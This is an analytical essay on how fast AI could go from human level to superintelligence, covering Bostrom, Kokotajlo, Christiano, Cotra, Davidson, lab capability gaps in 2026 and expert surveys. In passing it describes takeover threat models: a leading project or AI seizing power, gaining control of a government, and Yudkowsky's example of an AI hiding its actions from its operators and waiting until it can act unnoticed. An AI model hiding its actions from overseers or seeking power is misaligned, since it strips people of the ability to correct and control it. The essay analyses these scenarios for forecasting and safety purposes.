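Hanson's objection also applies mainly to small projects. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. Bostrom's lead-time example works just as well for a huge company with a large share of the world's AI researchers and chips.

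### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that growth would be spread over many projects but argued that one of them might still be able to take over the world. By "soft takeoff" he meant a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, a description he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future.

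He started with military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he expected the Germany of 1939 to defeat the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 3 years should be enough when everything happens 10 times as fast, and about 4 months at 100 times as fast.

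Kokotajlo also answered the objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. If each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that is public, the project with the most secrets is ahead, even if the others together discover far more. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

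In his scenario, the leader's one-year advantage shrinks to six months, which he equates to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That range is too high, because if change were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. Six months would match a 30-year lead only if change were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If one project is 100 ideas ahead and the field produces 100 ideas a year, the project is a year ahead. If public research speeds up tenfold and the project is still 100 ideas ahead, its lead shrinks to about five weeks.

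If projects shared nothing, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart, which stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows. If 90% of their acceleration came from a wind that pushed both cars equally, the distance would grow only slightly and the gap in seconds would shrink dramatically. He concludes that if the leader produced only a small part of the progress, keeping a 3-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a 3-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century.

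Kokotajlo still thought that a decisive advantage was possible if progress was concentrated enough. He thought it probably would be if one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of the government, for instance by using AI for lobbying.

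His correction affects Bostrom's example mainly before the crossover. In those nine months, both projects may depend heavily on public research, so a six-month lead could shrink to less than three months as progress speeds up. After the crossover, the leader's AI by definition does most of the work of improving itself. If the leader keeps that work secret, the follower gets little outside help, and any remaining lead should last.

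### The gaps in 2026

People can now measure the leads between AI projects, at least for released models. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. In late May 2026 the best models from five developers scored as follows:

| Developer and model | Score | Range of uncertainty | Months behind OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | – |
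| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 6.6 |

Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the last column divides each gap by that rate. The ranges overlap so much that even the order of the companies is uncertain. The lead can also change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score when Google released it on 19 February, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it two weeks later.

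The gap between the United States and China is larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in the spring that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between that figure and CAISI's estimate. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of difficult science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and developers can't train for questions they haven't seen.

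Estimates of the lag between projects also depend on how it is calculated. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* that companies release models at intervals, so there is rarely an earlier model with exactly the same score. Analysts can use the model with the nearest score above or below, or fit a smooth line. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones in early 2026. But at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months.

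Some reports describe a much narrower gap. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Both figures compare scores, and a 3% gap might take a week to close on one test and a year on another, so they can't establish whether a lead is longer than the final stage of a takeoff.

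The length of that stretch is unknown. Bostrom's example uses three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast of up to a year between AI that can do every human job and significantly superhuman AI, which is a similar though not identical period. With these figures and a shorter one, the rule gives:

| Lead | Length | Last stretch of 1 month | 3 months | 12 months |
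|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI over Google, May 2026 | 2.3 months | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI over Anthropic, May 2026 | 2.7 months | Yes | No | No |
| United States over China, average | 7 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States over DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States over China, maximum | 14 months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the leader would finish before the follower reached the crossover. If the last stretch took three months, several American companies would pass the crossover before any of them finished, but Chinese companies would not. If it took 18 months, as in Box 4, no lead in the table would be long enough for a "Yes".

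These answers depend on today's leads lasting until the takeoff. They may not, since the gaps are measured between released models, and a company might have a much better unreleased model. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could also widen the gap with China, leaving Chinese models up to nine months behind.

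Governments could change the leads more abruptly. If the United States nationalized and merged its leading companies, the nearest competitor would be a Chinese company about seven months behind, instead of another American company two or three months behind. If the last stretch to superintelligence took three months, that merger alone would mean that only one project finished, instead of several.

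## Takeoff measured by its effects on the world

Bostrom's baselines and the gaps between rival models both measure what AI systems can do. In 2018, Paul Christiano suggested measuring AI's effect on the world economy instead. His definition of "slow takeoff" became popular, and it can include transitions that Bostrom would call moderate or even fast.

### Four-year and one-year doublings

Christiano classifies takeoff by the growth of world output, the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow in his sense if output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if output doubles within a year without that earlier four-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his prediction that the four-year doubling will come first.

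Doubling in *n* years requires steady annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1:

| Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present rate) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise almost every path would count as slow. An economy that doubles in a year has usually also grown a little in the three years before, so it would complete a four-year doubling slightly before the one-year doubling ends.

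Here are two invented economies, both starting at 100:

| Year | Growth, slow path | Output at end of year | Growth, fast path | Output at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 10% | 119 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 15% | 137 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 22% | 167 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 35% | 225 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 60% | 361 | 10% | 131 |
| 8 | 100% | 721 | 150% | 328 |

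On the slow path, output more than doubles in the four years to the end of year 6, and the first one-year doubling comes in year 8. On the fast path, output grows by only 20% in the four years to the end of year 7, then multiplies by two and a half in year 8.

Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, but the slow path in the table fails this version of the test. If output had grown by 3% a year before year 1, it would have risen by only about 74% in the eight years before the first two-year doubling began. A path near the boundary can pass one version and fail the other, so the choice of four years and one year is somewhat arbitrary.

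Christiano wanted "fast" to mean faster than any plausible historical precedent. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo looked for periods in which world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One period that nearly qualified began in 1300. Output doubled in the next 300 years but hadn't doubled over the previous 1,200. However, it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it shrank between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth was partly a recovery.

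The slow path makes the world richer sooner, and at the end of year 7 its economy is almost three times as large as the fast path's. Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, earlier. In a written exchange with him (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that the comparison assumes superintelligence becomes possible on the same date either way. He thought that date depended on which of them was right about AI, and that a slow takeoff would reach its high point later than a fast one.

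### Slow takeoffs that last months

Christiano's test doesn't involve human-level AI or superintelligence, so it doesn't measure how long the step between them takes. Suppose that on the slow path a machine reaches Bostrom's human baseline at the start of year 8 and strong superintelligence five months later. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output doubled between years 2 and 6, but moderate by Bostrom's classification. If the step took five days instead, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's classification and still slow by Christiano's test.

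The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. An army might build a human-level AI, keep it secret, and take thirty years to turn it into a superintelligence. If the world economy grew by 3% a year throughout and then doubled within a year of the AI's release, the takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's.

A takeoff called "slow" in 2018 would often have counted as "moderate" in Bostrom's 2014 classification. Christiano thought it would probably take years, rather than months or decades, to get from AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year to AI that could make it grow by 100%. Christiano also pictured a change similar to the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution lasted 150 years, such a change would take between 18 months and 15 years, and most of that range is too short for Bostrom's slow class.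 A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, likewise describes this kind of slow takeoff as "by no means slow".

### Would weaker AI show up in output first?

Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff is that it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, so somebody will build a fairly powerful AI before anybody builds an extremely powerful one. The fairly powerful AI will have almost as large an effect on the world as the extremely powerful one, so growth should speed up well before superintelligence arrives. He thought most technologies had developed like this, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

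Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, just as the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was almost able to do so an hour earlier. But he argued that a system with 95% of the technology need not have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. In his example, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait, because it might be caught, while one that could hide everything would act.

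Yudkowsky also expected rules and institutions to hold back the weaker systems, as with vaccines, which already took far longer to approve than to design. Astral Codex Ten reports that he seriously suggested AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car, because, of the two, only selling the car requires government approval. He expected economic growth to stay close to its normal trend until the world abruptly ended.

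Much of the exchange was about chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky pointed out have most of what makes a human brain work but nothing like a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. The Astral Codex Ten article converts this into a timescale. People and chimpanzees have been evolving separately for about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since animals with complex bodies became common. The same fraction of the time since AI research began in 1955 is about a year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, output would not have time to double over four years first.

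Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build machines, so a small change could make chimpanzees' descendants much better at both. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to leave such large improvements unused for long. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before hiring any salespeople. Its sales would jump once it hired them, but few real companies would wait that long.

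Yudkowsky answered that evolution had selected people for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He thought this suggested that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability, whether or not anyone is aiming for it. Christiano's reply about self-improvement had the same form as his main argument. He said that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and it will already speed up progress somewhat.

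Alexander became convinced that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't count for much. Later events have supported part of each view. AI companies have sold a long series of steadily better models, as Christiano expected, and AI has already sped up AI research. But world output is still growing at about its usual rate, as Yudkowsky expected it would before superintelligence.

### Length, smoothness and starting date

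People use "speed" for at least three separate questions:

- How long does the transition last?
- Does AI improve smoothly, or in one or more large jumps?
- How soon does the transition start?

CeSIA's textbook treats the length of a takeoff and its smoothness as separate topics. It illustrates why length matters with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. In a slow takeoff, developers can discover a jailbreak and fix it in the next version. In a fast one, they might have to fix every such weakness before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify before they finished.

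Smooth progress can look sudden. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The AI improves at the same rate in both years, but people only notice when it becomes smarter than they are.

A smooth takeoff can also be short and start late. A commenter on the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) gives an example in which AI improves only because companies train it with more computing power. If AI first transforms the economy when trained with 3 × 10^33 operations, and becomes superintelligent at 10^34, companies need only 3.3 times as much computing power to get from the first point to the second. They might manage that in a year, even if they took thirty years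 to reach the first.

Conversely, a takeoff can start suddenly and still be slow. One discovery might take AI from far below human level to the human baseline overnight, and AI might then need thirty years to become superintelligent.

The starting date also affects policy. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for an early start followed by a slow, smooth takeoff. It argues that time during a takeoff is worth more than time before one, so people should be willing to start sooner if that makes the takeoff last longer. This argument depends on treating the length of a takeoff as separate from its starting date.

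In the LessWrong post, the author complains that many people think a "slow" takeoff means one that takes more calendar time. The author had long assumed this too, and suspects the confusion arose because Christiano expected both a smoother transition and a later one. The author worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and think they have many years. But a smooth takeoff might well bring superintelligence sooner than a sudden one, because AI would be helping with AI research for longer.

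A small calculation shows how. Suppose researchers need to do ten years' work, at today's pace, to build a superintelligence. In the sudden case, AI is no help until they have done nine years' worth, and then it makes them 100 times as fast. They finish after nine years and four days. In the smooth case, AI doubles their speed after every two years' worth of work:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 3.875 years

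The smooth case reaches superintelligence more than five years earlier than the sudden case, but its takeoff is longer if the machine reaches the human baseline when one year's worth of work remains. That final year's worth of work takes about three weeks in the smooth case and four days in the sudden case.

The post recommends saying "smooth" and "sharp", or going back to "soft" and "hard". Several readers objected that neither pair indicates how long the transition lasts, which they most wanted to know. "Long" and "short" would, but they sound too much like long and short timelines. Another reader thought the important question was whether one project or many would be at the centre of the takeoff.

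The most useful suggestion was to replace paired terms such as "fast" and "slow" with a unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". One commenter pointed out that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, and others only if it lasts more than ten years. Naming the unit removes that ambiguity, although people still have to say when the takeoff starts and ends. The same commenter prefers to measure from when senior officials realize what is coming to when AI systems become capable of taking over the world. That interval suits people planning a government's response, but its length depends on the officials as well as on the AI.

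### Losing control before output rises

Christiano's test would be a poor guide if people lost control of AI before the economy sped up. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this could easily happen. He focuses on the "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Better AI would lead to both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities in AI and take different amounts of time.

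New technology often takes years to spread through an economy. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganization, which can reduce output at first. But an AI seizing power might only have to neutralize its opponents, without waiting for every factory and office to adopt it.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonization. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for others to do much about it. The Industrial Revolution conventionally begins around 1760, and by his reading world output didn't take off until about 1850. If a slow takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but much faster, something similar to those conquests might happen before economists notice anything unusual.

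One commenter questioned the example by speeding it up to modern rates. In that version, American output doubles in 15 years (4.7% annual growth), about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven (10.4%). By the end of the seven years, an observer would suspect a new era of growth, so there would be some economic warning. But 10.4% is just over half the rate that Christiano's four-year doubling requires, and someone replied in the same discussion that control had been lost before growth looked unusual at all.

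Christiano wasn't persuaded by Kokotajlo's argument and still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies could develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier inventions. They might have months or years to make money from one system before a much better one arrived. This is plausible for downloadable software but less convincing for driverless cars or medical treatments, which need factories or official approval.

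Even when AI is widely used, output can also hide large differences in what it can do. Suppose a basket of goods and services costs $100, with half spent on software and advice and half on housing and haircuts. If AI makes the software and advice ten times cheaper and the housing and haircuts 10% cheaper, the basket costs $50, and the same money buys twice as much. If AI instead makes the software and advice 10,000 times cheaper, a reduction a thousand times greater, the basket still costs about $45, and the same money buys only 2.2 times as much.

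Kokotajlo would rather call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the point of no return has features such as warning incidents, awareness of the risk, several competing powers, a variety of AI systems, and a general sense that strange things are happening. These features describe what people want from a slow takeoff better than output does, but they are much harder to measure, since two people could watch the same five years and disagree about whether there had been enough warning.

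Forecasts should probably keep different endpoints separate, since a forecast for one isn't a forecast for the others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the time until an AI has a given ability, until it affects the physical world, until people are no longer involved in AI research, until the point of no return, and until a takeover is visible.

### Christiano's forecasts of November 2026

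Christiano's current views suggest that even a gradual takeoff could be short. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview of 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself.

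Paul Christiano put the risk of AI taking over in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceed at full speed. His main short-term worry is that AI is doing more and more AI research, which could quickly increase both the amount and the quality of that research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says this is close to what Christiano might have described a decade earlier, apart from the timing.

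A leading defender of gradual takeoff thinks the rest of the path could take less than a year. This is consistent with his earlier argument that useful, weaker systems would come before superintelligence, as they have. He never claimed those systems would take decades to improve.

However, the transition Christiano describes might not be slow by his 2018 test. World output has not come close to doubling over four years. If superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and growth immediately rose to 19% a year, the four-year doubling wouldn't finish until November 2031. The takeoff would count as slow only if the first one-year doubling began after that. Christiano had already given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance in his earlier debate with Yudkowsky.

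He also told Patel that there is "very little chance" of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He may have meant that the transition would be disorderly, not that AI would improve in a jump. Either way, summing up his position as "slow and smooth" would badly mislead people about what he expects now.

Later in the interview, Patel and Christiano discuss why AI companies' revenue growth is slowing when METR, a group that evaluates AI models, says AI progress has doubled. Revenue depends on AI much more directly than world output does. If revenue growth can slow while models improve faster, output could be a very late sign of a takeoff.

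### Years of progress per year

Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, proposes a measure closer to what AI could do in the world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, starts with the average pace of progress over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. Her measure is how many years' worth of progress, at the old pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

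On the fast view, automating AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology doesn't improve much. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI creates technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular machines and software copies of human brains.

On the slow view, AI still speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines also do the physical work of making chips, power stations and everything else AI needs. This takes longer, and people see effects in the physical world before AI can do all of science. Even so, the world becomes unrecognizable within years.

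Cotra thinks most people who doubt AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff. In their view, AI makes research modestly faster, or just stops it from slowing down. She suspects this explains why some people expect human-level AI within a few years and still aren't very worried.

Her examples, and the century in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, translate into very different rates:

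| Example | Calculation | Years of progress per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| AI only keeps research at its old pace | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| A century of progress in a decade | 100 ÷ 10 | 10 |
| A year or two between the technology of 2100 and that of 2200 | 100 ÷ 2 to 100 ÷ 1 | 50 to 100 |
| Six months' lead in AI gives 200 years' lead in weapons | 200 ÷ 0.5 | 400 |
| A century of progress in a week | 100 × 52 | 5,200 |

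This measure makes it easier to see what people disagree about. At a rate of one, a country six months ahead would have a six-month lead in weapons technology. At a rate of ten, the lead would be five years. At 400, it would be two centuries, and Cotra thinks the country could then probably impose its will on everyone else. Slowing AI down is also much more attractive to someone who expects a rate of 100 than to someone who expects a rate of one.

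Cotra's measure avoids some problems with measuring output. A new weapon or plague could matter enormously without anyone buying it, and it would still count as technological progress. But it is hard to say how many years of battery research equal one year of robotics research, or how long people would have taken to invent something they never invented. The measure also gives little warning under her own fast view, because physical technology would improve at close to the old pace until the AI was already vastly superhuman.

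Cotra adds that people who expect human-level AI in the next year or two often mean a relatively weak version. They therefore measure takeoff from an earlier point, which makes it look longer even if they agree with everyone else about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Fast capability and slow spread

Most people who doubt that AI will soon transform the economy can accept that it is improving quickly and still argue that businesses, laws and physical equipment will change much more slowly. Sarma and colleagues treat disagreement about how fast AI gains ability as separate from disagreement about how fast people put it to use.

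The survey they cite suggests that AI researchers expect a long delay between machines that outperform people at every task and full automation of labour. The gap between its median dates for the two is 69 years, down from 104 in a survey one year earlier but still far longer than most of the takeoffs that Christiano or Cotra discuss.

A forecaster can also see a serious chance of rapid progress and still expect full automation to come late. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI to control robots that can fold laundry at about human speed by next year.

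A takeoff can still be abrupt if AI spreads slowly at first. If regulation and old equipment keep moderately capable AI out of the economy, output will stay flat for longer, and might then rise suddenly when an AI becomes capable enough to get around those obstacles. The sceptics and Yudkowsky can therefore explain this year's ordinary growth in the same way, even if they disagree completely about what comes next.

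Physical experiments are a harder obstacle to overcome than regulation. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an AI that makes discoveries by testing ideas one at a time. Most ideas are useless, and some can be tested only after earlier discoveries. More intelligence helps the AI choose better ideas but does not make the tests faster.

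Luuk represents intelligence by a number, *β*, between 0 and 1. With probability *β* the AI picks the best available idea, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is:

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

When 5% of ideas are productive, an ordinary researcher with *β* = 0.1 picks one 14.5% of the time, and a superintelligence with *β* = 0.9 does so 90.5% of the time, which makes it 6.2 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, its advantage rises toward a limit of nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

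Luuk then ran each kind of agent 100 times in several simulated environments. These are the average times they took to make every useful discovery they could reach, when they began with 10% of the relevant knowledge:

| Agent | Digital tests, 1 time unit each | Physical tests, 100 time units each |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, *β* = 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| Superintelligent, *β* = 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| Best possible, *β* = 1 | 9.4 | 902 |

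Even the best possible agent needs 902 time units in the physical case. Luuk concludes that significant breakthroughs in the physical world would still take months or years, but accepts that AI could progress much faster where it can run its tests on a computer.

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. The model doesn't say how long that is in days. Since 902 time units are about nine tests, the result depends on what is being tested:

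| Time per test | Best possible agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 3.6 days |
| 1 day | 9 days | 3 months |
| 1 month | 9 months | 7.3 years |
| 1 year | 9 years | 88 years |

If testing a new material took a day, an AI might finish in about nine days, but if each test took a year, it would need nine years. The model therefore gives us good reason to ask how long the necessary experiments take, but it doesn't show that physical progress must take months.

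The ninefold limit also depends on the value of *β* that Luuk assigns to ordinary researchers. If it is 0.009, the limit is 100 times, and in the physical simulation the superintelligence is about 55 times as fast. Nobody has measured *β* for a real scientist. The model cannot represent an AI that learns about many ideas from a single test, and Luuk lists reusing earlier results and reasoning without experiments among its omissions.

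Luuk considers the fixed test time its strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent instruments that make later tests much faster. If the first three tests took a month each and led to an instrument that made the remaining six tests ten times as fast, the whole programme would take 3.6 months instead of nine. Luuk replies that people would have to test the instrument too. That is true, but they would have to do it only once.

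Running many experiments at the same time would also help, though not when each one depends on the result of the last. Theory can't always replace experiments either. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. Still, a superintelligence might gain a great deal of power without discovering new particles, and Luuk accepts that existing knowledge might be enough in some cases.

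Luuk's AI is superintelligent from the beginning, so takeoff by Bostrom's definition would be over before the first test. A system could go from the human baseline to strong superintelligence in a week and then wait nine years for its experiments. Bostrom would class that takeoff as fast, but Cotra's measure might show little change for much of the nine years.

Experiments would lengthen Bostrom's takeoff only if AI needed them to become superintelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks it might. An AI that is superhuman at AI research could still lack data from other fields, and might not be able to get it from more AI research alone. METR's finding that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic doesn't settle whether AI needs such experiments, because it concerns only AI research. If an AI has to learn medicine from patients and engineering from machines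 that break, it will have to wait for those results before it becomes superintelligent, and a takeoff that would otherwise last weeks could last years.

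## Forecasts of how long the takeoff will last

In *Superintelligence* (2014, pp. 65, 77), Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he didn't rule out a slow one. He accepted that such a rapid change would be unprecedented. He argued from general considerations about effort and difficulty, because nobody could yet measure how much AI was speeding up AI research.

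### Bostrom's argument in ten steps

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace reconstructs the argument, adding some assumptions that it seems to need:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. When AI reaches human level, recalcitrance will probably fall or stay the same.
3. Optimization power will increase after AI reaches human level.
4. The ratio of the two will therefore stay high for a while before the crossover.
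5. Either a high ratio before the crossover produces explosive growth, or the crossover is close.
6. So AI will go from human level to the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimization power will grow faster and faster, along with the AI's own ability.
8. Recalcitrance won't grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. So AI will go from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
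10. So AI will probably go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years.

Even if every step is right, the conclusion rules out only slow takeoffs. It gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff rather than a moderate one.

Grace considers step 5 the most controversial. Steps 2 to 4 describe a lot of effort going into a problem that isn't getting harder, which is true of many projects that never grow explosively. One commenter on the summary points out that attracting great interest is very different from rivalling the whole world as a source of useful inputs. Grace adds that the writer Kevin Kelly also attacks this step, because he thinks slower processes would soon limit how much faster thinking could speed up progress.

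Grace also looked at whether extra effort had sped up another technology, renewable energy. Rich countries' funding for it rose steeply in the early 1980s, but the measures of progress that Grace found showed surprisingly little response. This is only one example, but it is a reason to doubt that a surge in funding for human-level AI would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

Another comment questions Bostrom's example of an AI that reaches human level and then quickly reads everything, asking why it wouldn't already have read most of the internet by then. This objection has held up well, because companies trained language models on enormous amounts of text while the models were still far less capable than people. That source of sudden improvement was therefore mostly used up before it could shorten a takeoff.

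### What experts expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey they carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that a machine would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then estimated how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

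| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
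| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figures lean towards the views of the people most committed to building general AI, who gave 42% of the replies and expected the shortest transition. The most-cited researchers were more cautious, but only 29 of them answered.

Müller and Bostrom, who define a fast takeoff as one that takes less than two years, conclude that experts give it a low probability. Their definition includes many takeoffs that the 2014 book calls moderate. The period from 2 to 30 years includes the rest of the moderate class and the beginning of the slow one.

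One can make a rough conversion by assuming that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in each year after human-level AI, provided that it hasn't arrived already. A 10% chance in two years then becomes a 79% chance in 30 years, close to the median answer of 75%. The most-cited researchers' 5% becomes 54%, close to their 50%. On that assumption, the answers imply:

| Time after human-level AI | Everyone | Most-cited researchers |
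|---|---|---|
| Within a month | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Within 5 years | 23% | 12% |
| Within 10 years | 41% | 23% |
| Longer than 10 years, or never | 59% | 77% |

So the respondents probably leaned towards a slow takeoff, the class that Bostrom thought least likely. The conversion may even understate how long they expected the takeoff to last, because a machine could greatly surpass every individual in most professions and still fall short of strong superintelligence.

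Few comparable surveys have been done since then. In 2022 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, and their median answer was a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a larger and more recent survey, which is useful for arrival dates but not for takeoff duration.

Experts have also underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. People who underestimate progress before a takeoff might also underestimate it during one, but Todd didn't test that.

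### From classes to milestones

Cotra notes that takeoff speed traditionally means the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, and that both terms are "very slippery". Forecasters have therefore tried to choose start and end points that people could recognize, and to estimate the time between them.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) was an influential early attempt to forecast the length of takeoff. It measures the time from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when AI could do all of them. These thresholds depend on what AI is able to do, whether or not businesses have adopted it.

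The model estimates the length of the takeoff from the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. For example, if AI that can do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. If AI speeds up research enough to raise growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the transition takes three years.

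Assuming that AGI arrived by 2100, Davidson gave a 50% chance that the transition would take less than three years, a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years. He called these probabilities unstable. His model is now mostly of historical interest, because computing power and software both improved faster than he expected. It originally predicted AGI in 2040, but with newer data it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

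Davidson's interval also ends about where Bostrom's takeoff starts, because an AI that can do every cognitive task a person can do has at least reached the human baseline. A three-year transition in Davidson's sense could therefore be followed by a takeoff of any length in Bostrom's sense.

### The dated steps of *AI 2027*

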